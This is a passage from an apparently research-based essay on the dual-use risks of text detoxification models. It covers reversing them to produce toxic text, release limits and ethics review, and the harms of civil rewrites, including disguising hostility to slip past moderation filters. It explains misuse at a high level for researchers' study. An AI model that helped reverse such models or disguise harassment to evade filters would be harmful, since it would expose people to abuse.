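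The marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it, has probably fallen since 2020. Someone with an open language model like the ones Pletenev and colleagues used has little need for a reversed CAE-T5.

Defenders are also better placed here than in many other cases of AI misuse. A filter only has to detect toxic comments, whether or not a machine wrote them, and a website can install it for all its users at once. But defenders may not learn much from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe note that warning about misuse is redundant when a technology has only one obvious misuse, and the obvious way to misuse a detoxification model is to reverse it.

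Harassers could use a public filter to keep only the toxic rewrites that it misses. A University of Washington team tested a similar tactic with Grover, a model it built to generate fake news so that it could study the threat. When the team discarded the articles that its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject an argument that researchers sometimes use to defend a risky release, that another team would soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every detoxification team assumed that another would publish, none would ever hold anything back. Their objection doesn't apply to the argument in *MultiParaDetox* that anyone can make text toxic by adding obscene words, because that argument is about what harassers can do by themselves,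 which Shevlane and Dafoe's framework does take into account.

The framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out benefits of publishing that are unrelated to misuse, so a release that slightly helps harassers could still be the right choice.

The balance is different in chemistry. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Urbina and colleagues described a model that designs drug molecules and normally penalises predicted toxicity. They made it reward toxicity instead, which is the same kind of change as reversing the sign in TIDE. In under six hours, the model generated about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including some known nerve agents.

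The team published an account of the experiment but not the list of new molecules. Withholding that list protects people because few attackers could design such molecules unaided, although an attacker who had the list would still have to make them. Withholding a list of rude comments would protect hardly anyone, because people can easily write their own.

### What each limit stops

Detoxification researchers can limit misuse of what they publish in at least six ways. The table gives a judgment of how well each would work against someone who wants to make comments toxic.

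| Limit | What it stops | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics statement | Nothing directly, though it warns careful users | Anyone |
| Licence that restricts use | Open misuse by companies and others who could be sued | Anonymous harassers |
| Access on request | Casual and anonymous downloads | People who can rebuild the model or get a copy from an approved user |
| Staged release | Early use of the most capable version | People who can replicate it or are willing to wait |
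| One-way model | Toxification by changing a setting | People who can retrain it, or train another model on its output |
| Removing harmful material before training | Part of the ability | People who can retrain the model on toxic text |

Most of these limits work best against people with few technical skills. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, these people also gain the most from published code, since experts can often reconstruct it from the paper.

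### A licence written for models

Hugging Face hosts ParaDetox, the corpus from Logacheva and colleagues, and lists its licence as OpenRAIL++. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022) lets people use, modify and share a model for free, but forbids them to use it to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions. Turning a real person's comments into abuse and posting them would presumably break these terms.

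But ParaDetox is a dataset, and the licence covers models. The licence's definition of data ends, "The Data is not licensed under this License." The ban on harassment therefore doesn't clearly apply to someone who swaps the corpus's columns to train a toxification model.

In *Clarification on OpenRAIL++ License Applicability to Dataset*, the Hugging Face user achacona raised this problem about a related multilingual dataset, asking whether the licence covered the data and where to find the right text. A maintainer replied that Hugging Face has no equivalent licence for datasets, and that the team wants to allow academic and industrial use that serves only social good. The reply makes the team's wishes clear, but it is much vaguer than a list of forbidden uses.

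The licence suits finished models better, such as s-nlp's *t5-paranmt-detox*, a detoxification model with public weights (the trained parameters needed to run it). Even here, the wording may leave a gap. The restrictions also apply to derivatives, which include a new model trained on the first one's output so that it will "perform similarly". Someone could use the detoxification model's output to train a second model in reverse, so that it turns neutral text toxic. Its owner could argue that it is not a derivative because it does the opposite of the first, though a court might disagree.

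It is also unclear who could enforce such terms. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a blog post about a related licence, describes a hypothetical case in which one organisation releases a model, a company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass a person online. The post raises the question of whether the victim, the original organisation or the company could sue. Any of them would first have to identify the harasser.

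One advantage of the licence over withholding the model is that researchers could still test whether a model is reversible or generate examples to train a filter. The licence forbids harassing people but doesn't forbid generating toxic text as such.

### Controlling who gets a copy

Access on request is stricter, because the developer decides who receives the files. The Grover team published its code, but for several months researchers had to email to get the larger versions of the model. The team then made those versions public.

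Limits on publishing models, data and code have to be in place before the first public release. Another user has already duplicated ParaDetox, the corpus from Logacheva and colleagues, on Hugging Face. Taking down the original would not remove that copy or any that people have saved privately.

Withholding a new corpus may not achieve much either. *LLM in the Loop*, by Yuan, Nie and colleagues, replaced the crowd workers in the ParaDetox procedure with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which performed about as well. The researchers then used the same approach to build a corpus of hate speech paired with non-hateful rewrites. A harasser with a collection of toxic comments could therefore make a parallel corpus without paying people to write the non-toxic versions.

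A developer can keep tighter control by running the model on its own servers. A news site could send each draft comment to a hosted copy of CAE-T5 with the control code fixed to civil, so users couldn't make the model turn civil comments into toxic ones. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists access control and monitoring among five safeguards that AI developers now use. That report is about threats such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and monitoring on that scale would be excessive for rude comments. Hosting would also prevent other research teams from examining the model or adapting it to their own language. Kaffee and colleagues likewise warn that limiting access can hinder legitimate uses.

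Hosting platforms can restrict a model even when its creator doesn't want them to. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on posts from a notoriously offensive board on the forum 4chan and named it GPT-4chan. Kilcher had bots post its output on the same board and later put the model on Hugging Face, which first limited downloads and then disabled them. By then other people had copies. The bots had also finished posting before the model was public, so no limit on publication would have stopped them.

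### Staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the larger versions, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It planned to release the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where researchers tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public.

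Two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version of GPT-2. They wanted to show that a malicious person could do the same and that partial publication was therefore futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, also said OpenAI's delay was too long, since security researchers often wait only about a month. OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 that November.

The delay may have been useful despite the replication. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. Two computer science students could rebuild GPT-2, but most people who write fake reviews could not have done so in 2019. The delay kept the larger versions from those people for some months, though we can't tell from this whether it prevented any harm.

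A delay is most useful when defenders can use the time to prepare. A software company can write a patch, and a detoxification team could give websites its model's toxic rewrites to train their filters on before the public release. Without a plan like that, a staged release would only postpone the risk. It would also do little to limit misuse of a model as small as CAE-T5, which other people with the code can train in less than a day.

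### Removing the ability

A team that releases only a one-way model doesn't have to decide whom to trust, because the model has no toxic setting. Ordinary users lose almost nothing, since a website that wants milder comments doesn't need the other direction. Researchers who want to study the original two-way method would lose out unless the team gave them access separately. If the team also publishes the code for the two-way version, withholding the trained model stops only people who can't train one themselves.

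Developers can also remove harmful material from the training data. A detoxification model needs toxic comments as inputs because its task is to rewrite them, but a developer could make sure that toxic sentences never appear as text for the model to produce. This wouldn't remove whatever the underlying language model learned about insults from the web.

A recent example from cybersecurity suggests that removing harmful training data can be only partly effective. Constantin (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its model's training data before releasing the weights (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The announcement came amid fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell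 from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

The result looks somewhat better when measured by the model's failure rate on the test, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can usually try again after a failure.

The drop may be small partly because of how Moonshot did the filtering. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot filtered only the later material, the model would have kept what the base had already learned about hacking. Filtering from the start might remove more of that knowledge.

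A model's ability to write toxic text would probably be harder to remove than its ability to hack. Ordinary web text is full of insults, and DExperts showed with its anti-expert that a model needs few examples to learn to write them. Anyone who downloaded a model trained on filtered data could train it further on similar examples.

Moonshot also measured the harmful ability, tried to reduce it and published the scores, which detoxification teams rarely do. Outsiders can therefore see that most of the ability remains. Without the scores, readers might have assumed that removing the data had solved the problem.

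### Ethics boards and a checklist

A research team can choose among these limits itself, but several proposals would have other people check the decision. Some style transfer researchers want ethics review boards that include specialists in AI and language processing to examine projects before, during and after the work. They want companies to set up such boards too.

University ethics boards mainly protect research participants. According to Kaffee and colleagues, these boards typically review machine learning projects that involve human annotators or subjects, and rarely consider wider effects on society. A board could approve the pay and consent forms for a detoxification study without asking whether the model can also make text toxic. Kaffee and colleagues describe an alternative called an Ethics and Society Review, which examines research proposals for effects on society. In a trial,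 it influenced researchers' proposals. Review at the proposal stage would suit detoxification research, because a team can still decide to train a one-way model.

Kaffee and colleagues also define dual use for their field as the malicious reuse of research or tools developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes accidental harms, such as gender bias in machine translation, and projects whose main purpose is harmful. Using CAE-T5 to harass people would clearly count. GPT-4chan fits less well, because it generated offensive posts from the start and nobody had to reverse it.

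They based the definition and a checklist on their survey of language researchers, which ran from April to June 2022. It had 23 questions, and most of the 256 participants didn't finish it. Nearly all who did were in Europe or North America, and people who cared about misuse were probably more likely to finish.

Even in this group, concern didn't always lead to action. Some 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. About a third of respondents took no precautions. The most common precaution, taken by 23%, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse.

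Respondents mostly considered misuse while planning a project or writing the paper, and less often after submitting it. Kaffee and colleagues point out that harms are often easier to identify once a model or dataset exists. This is true of detoxification, since a team has to train its model before it can test whether the model is reversible.

The checklist has eight questions. The first five cover the intended use of the work and whether anyone could use it for:

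- surveillance;
- military purposes;
- harming or oppressing groups of people, especially marginalised ones;
- manipulation, such as spreading disinformation.

The other three are about prevention. They concern whether the researchers used available resources to limit misuse, had ethics training that covered it, and got approval from an ethics board that had reviewed the work for dual use.

Most detoxification teams would have to answer yes to the checklist's question about harming groups. But the checklist doesn't cover cyberbullying, which respondents had named as a risk of text generation. Kaffee and colleagues left it out because they thought it might overlap with oppression, though a harasser can use toxic rewrites against one person for reasons unrelated to any group. The checklist also doesn't ask whether the team tested for the misuse it describes, so a team could complete it without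 running its model in reverse.

### Conference rules in 2025 and 2026

Researchers publish much of this work at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The association's shared peer-review service, ACL Rolling Review, requires a checklist with every submission. One question is whether the paper discusses potential risks. The guidance mentions dual use and suggests precautions such as gated release, in which only approved users get the model. Authors can answer no if they give a reason, and doing so is not grounds for rejection.

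The ACL Rolling Review call for papers requires a limitations section but makes an ethics section optional. A team can therefore publish a reversible model without a separate ethics statement if it fills in the checklist honestly. Conference organisers may ask for more, since under ACL guidance they should set clear standards for disclosing dual-use risks.

According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers at EMNLP 2025 and later ACL events appear with their completed checklists. Readers can now see whether a detoxification team reported discussing risks and, if it didn't, what reason it gave. The changes that took effect in October 2026 deal with the supply of reviewers and the number of papers each author can submit, not with misuse.

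Papers can still fail on ethical grounds, but few do. ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences* records 262 papers flagged for ethical concerns at the association's main 2025 conference. Ethics reviewers examined 154 of them, found no real issues or only minor ones in 92, and rejected 10. At the European conference in 2026, they examined 49 of 98 flagged papers and rejected none. The figures don't include reasons for rejection, so they don't show whether dual use led to any. They may also miss some rejections, because ACL's *ethical review recommendations* encourage ordinary reviewers to reject papers over ethical concerns themselves.

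A reversible detoxification model would probably pass an ethics review. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. Detoxification teams routinely publish code for methods that others can reverse, so another such release would be within the norms. The guidelines also state that norms evolve. If most teams began releasing only one-way models, reviewers would have reason to question a two-way release.

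## Whether rewriting toward civility is always the safe direction

Rewriting toxic text to be civil can cause harm, though researchers who withhold toxic generation usually treat this direction as harmless. A civil rewrite can misstate what a person said, and a website can force one on people who don't want it. A hostile user can also rewrite an attack so that it gets past a filter.

### Changing what a person said

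When Laugier and colleagues checked 100 of CAE-T5's civil rewrites by hand, they found invented content in 34% and unnecessary additions in 17%. A rewrite could have both faults, so between 34 and 51 of the 100 had at least one. The invented content often made up only part of the sentence, and it was more common with longer comments. In one case, a crude remark that half of teachers don't care became "50% of teachers don't have a phd in anything", a factual claim the commenter never made.

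Neither figure covers what the researchers call position reversal, where the rewrite changes the commenter's opinion. CAE-T5 turned "the most idiotic post i have ever read" into "the most important thing i have read". Anyone who saw the second version under the commenter's name would think the commenter admired the post. The researchers give examples of such reversals but no count.

They suspect that the training data caused this, since toxic comments tend to be negative as well as rude. The labels don't distinguish rudeness from disapproval, so the model can learn that civil text is approving. The round trip in training would not necessarily correct this, because a model that turns "idiotic" into "important" and back recovers the original perfectly.

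The data can't be the whole explanation, because a newer model without CAE-T5's training made the same mistake. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, Park (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, rewrite 60 sentences twice, once with instructions to change only the words marked as harmful and once with freedom to rewrite the whole sentence. When told to change only the marked words in "That was a dumb comment—think before you speak", the model replaced "dumb" with "thoughtful" and left the rest alone.

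The problem with free rewriting is that it can change the message. It turned an accusation of lying and fraud into a remark that "it seems there might be a misunderstanding". Park had 31 people compare the two versions of every sentence without knowing which was which. The free version was the most common choice for 39 sentences and the narrow one for 15, and the other six had no clear winner. When people chose the narrow version, their most common reason was that the free one had changed too much. Of the 30 sentences that Park classed as mild, the free version was preferred for 26 and the narrow one for only one. Mild comments are the ones a rewriting tool can help with most, and for these people preferred the method that is more likely to alter the message.

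Newer systems do keep more of the original than CAE-T5 did. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, first trained a language model on a small set of human-written pairs, leaving out those whose two halves differed too much in meaning. The model then wrote several rewrites of each toxic sentence, and training favoured the ones with an above-average reward:

reward = λ × (probability that the rewrite is non-toxic) + (similarity to the original)

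The number λ sets how much civility counts relative to meaning. The table compares the result with other systems on the 671 ParaDetox test sentences.

| System | Transfer accuracy | Content similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewriters | 95.5% | 77.3% |
| DetoxLLM | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Logacheva and colleagues' model | 90.3% | 85.8% |
| YOPO, an adapted T5 model | 82.3% | 89.4% |
| Yu and colleagues' model, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 82.4% |

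DetoxLLM, which was not trained on this corpus, made nearly everything civil but lost much of the meaning, while YOPO kept the meaning but left more of the toxicity. Yu and colleagues' model did well on both, though its training rewarded scores much like these. A rewrite can also score high on similarity and still reverse the opinion. Changing "dumb" to "thoughtful" alters one word in nine, and Park warns that the similarity measure used in that study can give such overlap a high score even when the sentence now makes the opposite point.

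Human-written examples can leave out the original point too. Yu and colleagues gave comparison models a prompt with several examples, one of which rewrites a complaint that the Catholic Church welcomes unrepentant criminals more readily than married gay people. The civil version, "The church is full of unrighteous people", omits the complaint about how the church treats gay people.

### Suggestions and censorship

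Dale and colleagues anticipated the objection that rewriting people's messages is a form of censorship. They reply that social media companies already remove messages automatically, and that rewriting would be milder than removal. They also say that detoxification models should suggest edits rather than change a user's message without consent. Later teams take the same position. *SynthDetoxM* favours offering alternatives over enforcing edits, and Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, call for "suggestions, rather than forced corrections".

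Some evidence suggests that rewriting toxic posts distorts public debate as a whole less than deleting them does. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, studied 5 million political tweets from US users. They represented each tweet's meaning as 768 numbers, then measured how far the average and spread of those numbers shifted when they removed some of the tweets. Deleting the tweets that Perspective scored above 0.8, about 3% of the total, distorted the collection about as much as deleting four randomly chosen topics out of its 67. Deleting the same number of random tweets had no such effect. Almost all of the distortion was a loss of variety. The distortion was smaller when a language model rewrote the toxic tweets instead.

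A measure of the whole collection can't show whether individual authors would accept their rewrites. Deletion silences a person, but rewriting their attack as praise makes them appear to hold an opinion they reject. Asking authors for consent solves this only if they read the suggested rewrite and are free to refuse it.

Suppose a news site flags a comment, offers a civil version, and makes the author choose between posting that version and posting nothing. The site seems to meet Dale and colleagues' condition, since it never changes a comment without consent. The author gains an option if the site would otherwise have deleted the comment, but loses one if the site would have published it. In the second case, the comparison with deletion no longer justifies the rule. The site might also flag more comments, because asking for a rewrite seems gentler than deleting.

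For many comments, the rule would amount to deletion because no acceptable civil version exists. Dementieva and colleagues found that their annotators could rewrite only 1,103 of 3,521 toxic sentences in German, 1,007 of 2,328 in Hindi and 1,181 of 2,100 in Arabic. These shares partly reflect the project's definition of toxicity, which focuses on vulgar language and excludes deep insults and hate. The rule would be less coercive if commenters could write their own milder version or send the original to a human moderator.

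Whoever runs the tool also decides what it removes. Yu and colleagues' instructions to their model list insults, threats and hatred, but also "politically sensitive material". If a site required people to accept the rewrite, a model following those instructions could remove their opinions even when they weren't rude.

### Comments that classifiers misjudge

A compulsory rewrite would be especially unfair to people whose comments a classifier wrongly flags. Habibi and colleagues found that deleting toxic tweets affected insults against politicians most, but also removed many tweets about racism and Black Lives Matter, some of which were presumably abusive. They also cite evidence that swear words and innocent words that often appear near hate speech cause false alarms, and that moderation can catch people describing their own encounters with racism.

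Language models can also overreact to single words. Dementieva and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out toxic words in nine languages. The five most frequent in German included a word for asylum seekers and the word for "lying press", which are hard to remove without also removing a political opinion. The native speakers and experts who checked the results agreed with 98% of GPT-4's answers, but all the experts noticed that it overreacted to certain keywords.

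Reclaimed slurs could cause similar errors, because members of a group use them among themselves without hostility, though the same words are insults from other speakers. The *ModelCitizens* comparison indirectly supports this. Outsiders overrated the toxicity of content about some groups, and a classifier trained on their ratings would learn to do the same.

A system that standardises spelling could also erase a dialect. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote hateful text so that other models could train on it safely. The variety of individual words fell by about 12%, which they attribute to the loss of rare toxic words and non-standard spellings, though some of those spellings were probably typos or disguised slurs. Park, like Shao and colleagues, warns that toxicity classifiers may be biased, but neither study measures how often the classifiers misjudge a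 particular dialect or a reclaimed word.

### Hiding hostility from moderators

The other two harms fall mainly on the person whose comment the model rewrites. A rewrite can also harm the person the comment is about, if it hides the hostility without removing it. Yu and colleagues warn that people could use detoxification models to disguise harmful intent and evade moderation, and Shao and colleagues mention harmful text that looks "superficially safe". Neither team measured how often this works.

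Rewriting toward civility might not always be safe, because it could help someone get a demeaning message past a toxicity filter. A classifier accepted 96% of the rewrites from Yu and colleagues' model as non-toxic, and their average similarity to the originals was 82%. Those scores are good for someone with a fair complaint and a bad temper, but they would also suit someone who wants to demean another person, since much of the original content gets through. The scores don't show whether that content is still hostile.

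In some cases the harm clearly survives the rewrite. When Park's model removed only the swear word from an insult, it left "You're a waste of space". In 353 of the 981 judgments that favoured a free rewrite, the main reason was that the narrow version hadn't removed enough of the harm. A filter might still have caught many of those narrow versions, so the judgments don't measure how often rewrites evade filters.

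Habibi and colleagues print a more worrying example, a tweet that sarcastically thanked the Auschwitz museum for its hospitality toward Jews in the Second World War and added an antisemitic insult. The supposedly non-toxic version kept the thanks and replaced the insult with "I have strong feelings about this topic." A filter for offensive words would flag less of this version, even though the mockery remains.

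Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their model handles such implicit toxicity poorly, partly because its training data contained few examples of it. A filter trained on similar data would probably have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues recommend human oversight, which should help, though people can be misled too. In the HateBuffer experiment, moderators found softened versions of hateful comments less hateful than the originals.

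A rewriting tool probably adds little risk for a single comment, because anyone can write a polite insult by hand. It matters more to someone who posts hundreds. If the site provides the tool, hostile users can also learn from its suggestions what wording the site accepts. To measure the risk, researchers could rewrite a set of attacks and count how many pass an independent filter while readers still recognise them as attacks. They could then compare that number with the result for polite insults that people wrote without help.

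### What a rule based on direction misses

The harm from a rewrite depends on its direction, but also on who uses the model, whom the text is about and where it appears. Dale and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could detoxify its own answers before sending them. This would not misrepresent a human author, though it could still make an answer wrong. Shao and colleagues' rewritten training data can lose sarcasm and emotional intensity, but nobody publishes it under the original authors' names. A website that makes its readers' comments civil without telling them may do more harm than a moderator who makes civil comments toxic to train a filter, yet a rule based only on direction would allow the first and forbid the second.

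Detoxification research therefore needs to test whether rewriting toward civility causes harm of its own. Park recommends reporting leftover harm and excessive changes separately, because a combined score depends heavily on how the two are weighted. On 30 of the sentence pairs, the narrow method won 87% of automatic comparisons when only similarity counted and 23% when only toxicity reduction did. Using a language model as the judge didn't solve this problem. GPT-4o agreed with the most common human choice on 67% of the pairs where both had a clear preference, barely more than expected by chance given how often both preferred the free version.

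*AMEND* (2026) builds a similar separation into the rewriting system. Each of its automated critics scores one quality of a rewrite, and the system discards candidates that miss a minimum standard before it ranks the rest. Fluency therefore can't make up for lost meaning. Researchers still need to ask readers which side the author is on in the original and in the rewrite, which would catch reversals that similarity scores miss.

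The direction of rewriting can still be a workable default for deciding what to withhold. A developer usually knows which way a model rewrites text but not who will use it. Toxification also has fewer benign uses, and the main ones, such as training toxicity filters, involve specialists who could ask for access. It does the most damage when it works as intended, whereas most harm from civil rewriting comes from errors or from forcing changes on writers, and a site can reduce both by letting writers see, edit and refuse the suggestion.

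Disguised hostility is an exception, because here too the harm comes from a successful rewrite. Letting the author approve the suggestion doesn't help, since the author is trying to get a hostile message past the moderators. A team that follows the default would still need to check for disguised hostility before releasing a detoxification model.
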